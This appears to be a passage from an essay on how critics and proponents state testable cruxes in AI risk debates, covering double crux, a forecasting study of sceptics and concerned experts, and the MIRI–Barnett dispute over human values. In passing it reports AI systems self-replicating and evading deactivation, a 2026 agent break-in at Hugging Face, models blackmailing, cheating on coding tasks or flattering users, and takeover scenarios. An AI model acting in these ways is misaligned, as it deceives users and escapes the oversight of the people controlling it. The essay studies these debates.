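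The instructor who wrote CFAR's best-known account of double crux also replied that he had intended it as a starting exercise that people could learn in an hour or two and that would give them a fraction of an experienced philosopher's skill. It didn't have to be the best way to resolve disagreements. He acknowledged that he hadn't published this aim before and that his colleagues might not share it.

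The critic suspected that this kind of defence was a retreat. Under pressure, double crux seemed to change from a specific search for a shared crux into a set of good habits, such as cooperating and being willing to change your mind. Nobody objects to those habits, and people can have them without looking for cruxes. The instructor answered that the search causes the habits. Telling people to be cooperative hadn't worked, he said, but they became more cooperative when he asked them to look for cruxes. That is a definite claim about teaching, and a trial could test it by giving one group the same lesson without the cruxes.

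CFAR's evidence was mostly reports from its instructors and workshop participants. The critic thought such reports would be favourable whether or not the technique worked, since participants had chosen to come, often at considerable cost, and enjoyed the company. The instructor did name results that would greatly reduce his support for double crux. One would be learning that at least half of the people who had told him it was valuable later found that the benefit hadn't lasted. Another would be teaching it to four serious doubters who all said his explanations added nothing useful or new. These are good mind-change statements, though neither has a date.

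### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much longer joint search, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. In a tournament the year before, all 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Rosenberg and colleagues had expected each of them to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%.

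Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and tried to produce cruxes. Moderators guided about 35 of these calls. The participants also argued on an online forum, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, partly because the researchers gave the sceptics extra reading that made the case for concern.

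The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes forecasting each one. They then rewrote a few of the best questions more carefully and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened.

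The two groups ended almost as far apart as they had begun:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
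| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The discussions caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. One more sceptic raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

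Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers asked each side to summarise the other's best arguments, the summaries closely resembled what the other side had written for itself. But some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes more than eight weeks to reach.

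The search was more successful at showing what each side believed. "The risk from AI is low" could mean that a catastrophe is unlikely this century, or that AI will probably never do severe harm. The median sceptic held the first, more modest view, expecting very capable AI by 2100 and giving a 30% chance of severe harm over the next thousand years. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The 30% estimate includes harm from misuse, so it isn't purely about alignment, but it does rule out the second reading.

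The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they put more trust in long arguments. Like the assumption about being on the Moon, these assumptions determine which evidence a person thinks matters. But an assumption about how far to trust theory is very hard to turn into a question that resolves by 2030.

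### How much one question is worth

The researchers compared the candidate cruxes using two measures. One is the value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one. It depends on how likely the event in the smaller question is and how much that event would change the person's mind.

In one example, someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the probability of the crux at 20%. If the crux occurs, they will go down to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will go up to 29.7%. These numbers pass the consistency check for mind-change statements, since

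0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A simple way to measure the crux would be the average size of the shift. This person has a 20% chance of moving down 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up 4.7 points, so the average shift is about 7.5 points in size.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more important than one from 15% to 18%. It starts from the uncertainty in a probability p:

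h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when someone is certain and greatest at 50%. The value of information is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer. With logarithms to base 10, which reproduce the published figures, the uncertainty is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. So

value of information = 0.244 − (0.20 × 0.101 + 0.80 × 0.264) ≈ 0.013

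A perfect oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. That was roughly typical of the study. The median concerned participant's own best question was worth 5.3% of an oracle, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%.

The sceptics' percentage is higher only because they had less uncertainty to remove. A question that would move a sceptic from 1% to either 3.4% or 0.4% is worth about 9% as much as an oracle. The consistency check also limits how much a confident person can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%.

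Many popular topics had no value to the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations that AI systems in different fields pursue subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any goal. Both groups considered this tendency important, but some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, or wondered who would decide what counted as one. The topic may well have contained a crux that the question didn't capture.

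For both groups, the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. It makes sense to learn from people whose judgement you trust, since they would presumably have a good reason to change their minds. But a critic would learn very little from the answer about which version of a claim somebody holds, because it would not include that reason.

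A question can reveal a lot about what would change someone's mind even if its expected value of information is low. The sceptics said that if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1.3%. They thought these events so unlikely that the question had almost no expected value of information. A critic who wants to know what would change a proponent's mind should therefore ask about unlikely events too.

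### Which questions would bring people closer

The value of discrimination measures how much two people can expect a question to reduce their disagreement. In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't:

| | Chance of explosive growth | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
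|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Bob | 44% | 90% | 0.7% |

They are now 39 points apart. Once they know about growth, they will be less than one point apart whatever the answer is, so the growth question is almost a perfect double crux.

The example works only because Alice and Bob disagree about growth. Suppose that they both gave it the same probability, c, and that Bob would remain the more worried of the two in either case. By the same rule that makes each person's beliefs average out,

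gap now = c × (gap if it happens) + (1 − c) × (gap if it does not)

If two people assign the same probability to each possible answer to a question, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer, because the expected gap between their views afterward equals the present gap. People looking for a double crux should therefore look for events that one side expects and the other doesn't.

Alice and Bob disagree a lot because they haven't settled the question about growth. So a large disagreement doesn't imply that there is probably no single question that would greatly reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests otherwise in its summary of the study, on the grounds that if there were such a question, people would already disagree less.

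The real participants found no crux this good. One of their best shared cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and evade attempts to deactivate them "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

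The group medians help explain why the effect is so small. If the answer is yes, the sceptics' median estimate will rise tenfold, but only to 1%. If it is no, the concerned group's median will be about 23%. The researchers did not ask what would happen if several cruxes resolved in the same direction, which might close more of the gap.

Small changes in how the researchers asked questions may also have affected the answers. They asked participants nearly the same question about METR twice, first as a ten-minute forecast and later as an hour-long one. The concerned group's median probability for the event was 40% the first time and 25% the second. The event would have changed their median estimate of catastrophe by eight points the first time and about two the second. With only 11 people in each group, the exact ranking of most cruxes isn't reliable.

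The question about METR can stay open until the end of 2030. Both groups might want to cite the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but a break-in would not settle the question, because an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities. A reader of the summary also noticed that the third ability, evading deactivation, is ambiguous. A system might only need to rent space from several cloud companies and restart any copy that somebody shuts down, or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. Unless the researchers decide between these before 2030, the two groups could disagree about the answer to a question that was meant to bring them together.

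In the earlier tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, but the experts were closer. The institute leaves open how much such results should raise trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100.

### "Extinction" and "existential catastrophe"

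The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people remain or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. A commenter on the institute's summary complained that parts of the report nevertheless referred to extinction, and that some of its arguments applied only to extinction. The commenter agreed with the concerned group about how likely extremely bad outcomes were, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than such outcomes.

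The complaint is fair, and the study's design made the problem worse. The researchers chose the sceptics for their low estimates of extinction risk and the concerned participants because they were expected to give high estimates of existential catastrophe risk. The sceptics' most valuable crux was also about extinction. The definition of catastrophe leaves out an outcome that many pessimists fear, in which AI systems permanently take control but several billion people survive. One of the concerned participants lowered their estimate during the project partly because they had come to expect a different kind of AI takeover, so they may have been just as worried as before.

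Several of the sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places. That is a good argument against extinction, but it does little to show that people would keep control of AI systems. A critic who wants to know whether a sceptic is optimistic about alignment therefore has to ask about control directly.

The researchers partly checked how much the definition of existential catastrophe mattered by also asking about AI killing more than 60% of humanity. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe and 32 times theirs for the deaths of more than 60% of humanity. So the definition accounted for some of the disagreement, but much of it remained.

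The same commenter found it hard to interpret the question about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. They were unsure whether this included a world in which people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests, or one in which people gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. Some of the 405-year gap between the two groups' answers may come from respondents interpreting the question differently in such ways.

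### What scientific adversaries thought of working together

Scientists who disagree sometimes collect new data together, as the consciousness researchers did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects about whether the work had been worthwhile. Most found an adversarial collaboration harder than an ordinary project, largely because the two sides had to agree on definitions and methods beforehand. Serious quarrels were rare. Most thought the resulting work was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. All but two said they would do it again, though nine of them would do so only in the right circumstances.

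Far fewer had clearly changed their minds. About 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none, and for 41% the answer was complicated. Some said, for example, that they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, and one said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open.

No one said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. In a fair sample, some people should have lost, so either the studies rarely produced a loser, the losers didn't realise they had lost, or the losers didn't answer the survey. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, but every reply came from a project that its members had published or nearly finished. No one replied from the one collaboration they knew had broken down. The survey therefore probably overstates how pleasant the method is.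 It also relied on people's memories of what they used to believe, which Tetlock's own earlier research gives good reason to distrust.

The most useful testimony for alignment researchers came from the neutral arbiters who settle disputes between the two sides. They could see which choices each team would have made alone, and how those choices would have led to confident but contradictory results. An opponent who has to approve the design can object to a weak baseline before anyone collects data, even if neither side changes its mind about the theory.

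The participants recommended choosing a trusted arbiter and writing a contract-like agreement before the work begins. The same advice would suit a double crux between two people who disagree about RLHF. They could write down the shared crux, what each expects, and what each will say in public after either result.

### What a joint search reveals about a claim

A crux, like a failure condition, rules out a version of the claim only if it would matter to one version and not the other. "I would change my mind if users hated the chatbots" doesn't distinguish the versions, so a critic has to keep asking until the proponent either names something like the test on problems that raters can't judge or says that such a test wouldn't matter.

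Imagining the crux settled is a good way to catch wording that fits both versions. The critic in the RLHF example thought correct answers would be enough until they pictured getting them. Ambiguities can still slip through. Participants in the forecasting study worked for weeks with written definitions, and readers still found more than one meaning in "evade deactivation". Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that when two people consider the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?", the more worried one may picture a system defying a government, while the other pictures something that barely meets the question's criteria. They would then be giving probabilities for different events.

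Joint searches are better than the other techniques at getting the answer in the proponent's own words, because each side states its own cruxes. But somebody usually has to turn the conversation into a precise question, and in the forecasting study the researchers did much of that work. They also calculated, rather than asked, how worried people would be if an event didn't happen.

A private conversation usually leaves no dated record unless the participants write their cruxes down, as CFAR advises. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded every forecast but gave the participants aliases. This may have made people more candid, but if the participant they call Riley is badly wrong in 2030, nobody outside the study will be able to ask Riley why.

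## How proponents accept, narrow or refuse the request

Unlike the people in the forecasting study, most proponents have not volunteered to explain their beliefs. When a critic asks which version of a claim they hold, they may commit to an answer that somebody could check, settle for the modest version, reply that the critic has misread the claim, or refuse to answer.

### One case of each

In a GPT-4-era discussion, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, doubted that the good behaviour of language models was much evidence about how a truly general intelligence would behave. When a questioner asked what would change his mind, he committed himself to a test. While writing software, an AI would have to run into an unsolved mathematical problem, notice it, derive new theory to solve it, build more theory on top of that, and finish a program that works. AIs would have to do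 this often and in most fields. If a system built much like today's could do it and still had the safety properties of a language model, Ruthenis would count that as significant evidence against his view.

This answer gives an observation and the direction of the change, but not its date or size. The questioner complained that very few living people could pass such a test unaided. Ruthenis agreed that the bar was high and was unhappy about it, but he thought the subject required it. His condition about safety also leaves him some room, since he and a critic could now disagree about whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face meet it.

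Holden Karnofsky had written that arguments for AI transforming the world later than 2100 were "reasonably close to nonexistent", and Matthew Barnett replied on Twitter that he had given a few. In Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky stood by the sentence but defended a much weaker claim than its wording suggests. He said Barnett had offered reasons why AI might take longer, whereas he was looking for an overall forecast of a date after 2100 that took both those reasons and everything else into account. He added that he might stand by the sentence even if somebody produced such a forecast, because he had been writing in shorthand, which makes it hard to know what would refute him.

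The philosopher William MacAskill criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he told its author, "you do misunderstand my views". He also conceded that he had badly worded a sentence about governing the computing power behind AI, and he supplied a new statement, that it would be extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI down. A complaint of misreading is much more useful when it includes a replacement statement that critics can quote.

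Outright refusals rarely appear in print, probably because people who don't want to answer don't reply. Ruthenis came close to one later in the same discussion, when the questioner proposed that he hold a public dialogue about predictions with some of his opponents. He said he would join if any of them were keen, but he expected little from it. Arguing about what would count as evidence felt to him like "too-meta fake work" compared with finding some.

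### What did MIRI say about human values?

The fullest record of proponents replying that they were misread concerns MIRI's older writings. Matthew Barnett asked in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) whether GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger more hopeful about alignment.

In a 2007 essay on wishes, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie-like device to get your mother out of a burning building, and the device throws her out of it. Other people had already asked MIRI a cruder question than Barnett's, which was whether it had been wrong to think that AI would fail to understand what people want, since GPT-4 would obviously know better than the device. MIRI usually answered that the genie understands but doesn't care. Barnett accepted that answer, and he wrote more than once that he was not accusing MIRI of having expected AI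 to misunderstand people.

Barnett claimed more than that GPT-4 understood human values, but he did not claim that it cared about them. MIRI had written about "value identification", the problem of producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but people can consult an explicit function and could in principle give it to another AI as a goal. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function, because it answered moral questions sensibly in plain text, nearly as well as an average person, and generally did what users meant. He concluded that this part of the problem looked easier than MIRI had said, even if GPT-4 cared about nothing.

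The dispute that followed involved four claims, and the participants often answered one of them with evidence about another:

| Claim | MIRI's side | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would understand human values | Always expected this | Agrees that they expected it |
| People can get a readable function that judges outcomes about as well as a person | A small part of the problem | GPT-4 nearly provides it, and MIRI had said it would be hard |
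| The function stays reliable when a far more capable system pursues whatever it rates highly | The hard part of specifying values, according to Soares | An unreasonable standard that MIRI's early essays did not set |
| The system cares about the function | Most of the problem | Unsure how hard this is |

Yudkowsky answered mainly about the claim in the first row. He said he had never, since 1996, thought that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. MIRI's arguments, he said, concerned getting values into a system's preferences, and the complexity of those values mattered because complex values are harder to get in than simple ones. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, where bearings are necessary but were never the main obstacle. Barnett replied that he had never attributed the belief about prediction to MIRI,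 and that Yudkowsky seemed to be answering "a stock character" made up of earlier critics.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI as good with language as GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. He denied that it made alignment much easier, since MIRI had never thought that poor language skills were a large part of the difficulty, and he asked how, concretely, better skills would help. One critic suggested making systems reason in text that people can read, but Bensinger doubted that this solved a major part of the problem. The suggestion has still turned out to matter, because Apollo Research's fourth claim about OpenAI's models, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, relies on much the same idea.

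Soares made the most effort to find out what Barnett meant. He tried twice to state Barnett's argument, and Barnett accepted the second attempt as the closest. Soares then objected that the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, and that answering ethical questions as well as a person does not achieve this. Barnett asked him to name something people can do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares at first declined because he thought the question rested on a misunderstanding. He then proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He did not expect the coming generation of models to invent an indirect answer such as "do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer".

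Another defender of MIRI pointed out that the instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers what is good is also a very short specification of human values, but nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. A critic replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system's own thinking. That reply is reasonable if developers can ensure that the system keeps acting on the model's judgement, which again depends on whether the system cares about human values.

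### How far the old texts settle it

Barnett's best evidence is a 2017 talk in which Soares said that most of the "critical work" lay in designing a process by which an AI learns values and in making sure that the AI then pursues what it has learned. Soares had also written in 2016, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." These statements make it hard to maintain that MIRI saw only getting an AI to care about the values as difficult.

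Other passages support MIRI. Soares warned in the abstract of his 2016 paper that a machine that understood its designers would not necessarily act as they intended. MIRI wrote in its technical agenda that it was not enough for a system to be "smart enough to figure out the intended goals". MIRI did call writing out people's full intentions "implausible if not impossible" in the agenda, but suggested that a system could learn them from data, much as it learns to recognise cats. GPT-4 learned from data, so its success does not contradict the agenda.

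The texts set different standards for how good the function had to be. In the essay on wishes, Yudkowsky described the missing content as all the judgements "you would make", which he took to be complicated but finite. Barnett reasonably read this as a human standard. But in a footnote, Barnett also quoted a page on value identification that describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and outputs "our true intended notion of value". A chatbot that answers questions in English falls far short of that. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) sets a lower standard, that a powerful AI be very likely not to kill everyone, but this applies to the outcome and doesn't fix how accurate the function must be.

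The record clears MIRI of the cruder charge but supports Barnett's claim that MIRI thought specifying values would be hard. It cannot show whether GPT-4 meets MIRI's old standard, because MIRI never settled on one. Later testimony doesn't establish what the standard was either. Soares recalled Yudkowsky saying long ago that the difficulty begins where human approval stops being a guide, but he had not looked up the source. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay on wishes saying that its device was not an AI. One reviewer of the dispute found the note implausible if it was meant to deny that the story was a parable about AI. Yudkowsky regretted that nobody had archived MIRI's old conversations in one searchable place.

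Both sides could also have been right about how much GPT-4 should have changed MIRI's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success requires both specifying values and getting a superintelligence to care about them, and that MIRI gave the first a 50% chance and the second 10%. The overall chance was then 5%. If GPT-4 raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance nearly doubles to 9%, as Barnett would want, but a person at 9% is still very pessimistic. If MIRI had given the second part 80%, the same news would have raised the overall chance from 40% to 72%. The gain in percentage points depends on the chance of getting a superintelligence to care, which is the part Barnett said he was uncertain about.

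A year later Barnett had not changed his mind, but he thought his wording had been careless and that answering MIRI's framing had been a mistake. He restated one of his main ideas, which was that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal with rigid literalness, while today's language models mostly do what users mean. This claim is easier to defend because it no longer depends on what three people believed. It also limits the conclusion to current models, so a critic could fairly ask whether he still holds the original claim about MIRI, and apparently he does.

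### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In November 2025 Barnett returned to the subject with his co-founders at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had an obvious stake in the question, and they acknowledge in their first sentence that critics think their company's work will destroy the world.

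Barnett and colleagues took the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be that AIs trained by anything like present methods will end up with alien preferences, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. They asked for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, and they thought Yudkowsky and Soares had no such theory. They argued that the two had foreseen neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, yet kept saying that their theory had always fitted the new evidence. They concluded that "the result is the same" whether Yudkowsky and Soares were reinterpreting their past claims or had made those claims too vague to be proven wrong.

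Nobody can test a claim that is vague or that its proponents reinterpret under pressure. The difference matters for judging the proponents, because reinterpreting a claim under pressure is a retreat, while a vague claim may be honest. The essay also leaves out a third possibility, that the old claim was clear and the critics remember it wrongly. The dispute about human values contains at least two of the three, since MIRI was clear that a superintelligence would understand people but vague about how good a specification had to be. Bensinger's concession about language skills also shows that MIRI's staff did not treat every surprise as something their theory had always allowed.

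Yudkowsky and Soares offered some evidence from existing systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. Barnett and colleagues replied that people do all these things, so the examples support "human drives" better than alien ones. But people have done almost everything, so Barnett and colleagues also need to say what would count against their own theory. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, S.K. proposed a behaviour that doesn't look human, the preoccupation with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models developed. Both sides could write down in advance which behaviours would count as alien.

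S.K. also argued that human drives would be little comfort, given what people did in Nazi Germany. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly thought that any single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous. S.K. added that even a 20% chance of genocide would be enough reason not to build a superintelligence. These are serious arguments, but they support a weaker claim than the one in the book's title. Someone persuaded by them should oppose building superintelligence, but need not believe that its preferences would be alien or that everyone would die.

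In several forum replies, commenters objected to the demand for evidence itself. One said that an argument about future systems can be sound before any system shows the behaviour, and that when researchers produce it in an experiment, critics dismiss it as artificial. The complaint about shifting standards is fair, but the point about future systems repeats the scope reply, which, as Turner argued, doesn't exempt premises about what training does from the need for evidence.

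Yudkowsky's own defence, which he had made before the essay appeared, is that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them. His defenders have supplied examples. You can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but you can predict that it will beat you. You can't say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is

(1/2)^60 ≈ 1 in 10^18

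These examples show that such predictions are possible, and they are a good excuse for not having foreseen GPT-4. But a theory should still predict something before the end. The theory that makes the atom's decay almost certain within an hour also gives it a 50% chance in the first minute and 75% within two. Similarly, another participant in an earlier discussion said that an astronomer who knows an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will be next month.

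Barnett also objected in that discussion that the chess analogy depends on assumptions that each need their own argument. We trust the chess prediction because we know the rules, the players and what winning means. Applying the analogy to AI requires assuming that a single AI is playing against a united humanity, that it wants to win, and that winning involves killing people. Pessimists may have arguments for these assumptions, but then those arguments support the conclusion and the chess analogy adds little.

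The reply that troubles the Mechanize founders most is that optimists share the blame for the lack of a test. One commenter imagined a dog in a burning house. People who warn that the fire will kill the dog have made many predictions that differ from those of people who said the fire would go out, but none that differ from those of people who expect the fire to grow and somehow spare the dog. Barnett and colleagues do have a definite expectation, that developers will be able to find and fix problems during a long period when AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. But they gave no number or date that would show this expectation had failed.

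Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have answered the essay directly, and its authors don't appear to have answered S.K. The person who posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended it there, after explaining that they hadn't written it or read the book.

### Good reasons for refusing

One reason to refuse is that an early answer can focus attention on the wrong question. Soares made a prediction about a model trained on old text because Barnett had asked for one, but warned that it only tangentially tested the ability he cared about. If a critic had built a forecast around it, a model that passed would have counted against Soares without changing his view much. This reason is strongest for a researcher who is still working out an idea and asks nobody else to rely on it, and weak for a proponent who is already asking a regulator to act.

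Critics may also use an answer against the proponent later. In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he replied, "Well said." Barnett quoted this 13 years later as a sign that Yudkowsky had expected AI to understand language only just before it became superhuman. A commenter who looked up the exchange thought it was about how quickly one ability would follow the other. Proponents who expect their answers to be used this way have reason to avoid casual ones. They have a much weaker reason to refuse a careful written answer, since a clear statement of their view is the best protection against an old remark.

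A group may have no single view to report. Barnett noted that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger are separate people with their own opinions, and then mostly discussed them together. Barnett and colleagues complained that the AI safety community has no unifying text, so they chose a book by its best-known figure. Members of a loose community can reasonably decline to answer for one another. A company that publishes a safety policy can't decline on the same grounds, because it issued the policy as a single organization.

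Ruthenis's reason was that arguing about evidence takes time away from gathering it. He thought such long-standing disagreements had rarely ended in agreement, and preferred that each side publish full essays against the other. He is right that these discussions can go on for weeks and tire everyone. But stating what would count as evidence can take ten minutes, as his own description of the software test shows, and it helps researchers choose what to gather. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later wished it had first worked out what an ideal SAE should do on its test. Ruthenis's reason is strongest when someone has already answered once and the critic wants another round.

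### Excuses after a failed forecast

A proponent who did commit may still explain the failure away. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock listed seven defences that experts used when events went against them. Four have a recognisable counterpart in arguments about alignment:

| Defence | What the expert says | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet conditions | The forecast assumed something that didn't happen | AIs don't yet plot against people because none could succeed |
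| Outside shock | Something beyond the theory intervened | AI became powerful through more computing power, without improving itself |
| Off on timing | It will still happen | Superintelligence may yet follow language understanding within a few decades |
| Too unpredictable | Nobody could have forecast this | The path to superintelligence is harder to predict than the endpoint |

S.K. used the argument about unmet conditions, and the one about timing comes from the commenter who looked up the 2010 exchange. The example of an outside shock concerns Yudkowsky's old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky had expected AI to become powerful by improving itself. In a published conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he said that applying huge amounts of computing power was another way to get powerful AI, not a flaw in his idea of self-improvement. He did admit that he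 had let an audience sympathetic to Hanson influence him too much, which is an unusual admission because it implies that he should have trusted his own view more.

Tetlock's other three defences are that the forecast almost came true, that it erred in the right direction, and that an unlikely event simply happened. Pessimists and optimists about alignment may use these too, but the disputes described here contain no clear case.

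Any of the seven defences can be correct, since conditions do go unmet and unlikely events do happen. Tetlock complained that experts used these defences mostly when they had been wrong. Experts who had been right seldom added that they had only just been right, or had been lucky. A critic can therefore ask whether the proponent would have discounted a success for the same reason. To be consistent, S.K. would have to discount the misbehaviour of AIs too weak to take over.

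Tetlock described what people do after a particular forecast fails. Boudry and Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, looked at how whole belief systems avoid refutation. They distinguished arguments that defenders bring in from outside, which they called immunizing strategies, from features built into the theory that have the same effect. A conspiracy theory, for example, has a built-in defence because it predicts that the conspirators will hide the evidence.

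The suspicion that an AI behaves well only to hide its goals also has a built-in defence against contrary evidence, like the reply of Hare's lunatic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a model's friendly words are weak evidence about its goals, since developers trained it until it produced them. Barnett and colleagues answered that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody has trained the coworker to seem generous. A built-in defence is also much less suspicious when researchers can test it separately, as they did by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

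Boudry and Braeckman connected Shackel's motte-and-bailey to a strategy in which a skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of a theory and may then "accuse his critics of misrepresenting his position". An honest proponent who has been misread will make the same accusation, so the accusation alone reveals very little. What the proponent does next is more informative. After their complaints, Soares restated Barnett's argument and made a prediction, and MacAskill wrote a sentence that critics could hold him to. Someone who was only dodging would have had little reason to do either.

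### Getting more people to answer

Sharing a private draft is the easiest way to get a correction. In a published email exchange, Rohin Shah sent Yudkowsky and Ngo his summaries of their debate before putting them in a newsletter. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other points for someone else. He suggested calling it his argument in the dialogue with Ngo. This small change in wording removed a claim about Yudkowsky's beliefs that he did not accept. Another newsletter writer posted a first draft of his commentary under Barnett's 2023 essay, and a reader told him that he had misunderstood Barnett's position.

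Proponents may also be readier to answer a critic who accepts the same risk. Barnett offered to make a precise prediction about how well AI would soon judge outcomes, and to bet on it against anyone who disagreed. The person who questioned Ruthenis apologised for requesting information that took much more effort to give than to ask for. He had suggested a test himself, and when it did not satisfy Ruthenis, he asked for the most similar test that would. Ruthenis called this a "nice way to elicit the response" and described the software test. The question worked partly because Ruthenis could correct the suggested test rather than only accept or reject it.

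Blame makes people less willing to admit that they have changed their minds. One reviewer of the 2023 dispute thought that nearly everyone, MIRI included, had become more hopeful about extracting human values from an AI. To avoid provoking more defensive replies, he wrote that "we" had changed our minds. Another reviewer blamed Barnett's confrontational tone for much of the lack of progress. Neither account shows what would have happened with a gentler essay, and a few exchanges among people who mostly know one another can't establish a general rule.

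How critics use a concession also matters. Barnett quoted Bensinger's admission about language skills in a footnote to support his case against MIRI. This was legitimate, but onlookers might conclude that conceding a point only gives the other side something to quote. The exchange between Soares and Barnett was more productive. When Barnett repeated what he was not claiming, Soares thanked him, apologised for making him repeat it, and said which interpretation of Barnett's claim he had now dropped. Soares made his prediction later in the same conversation.
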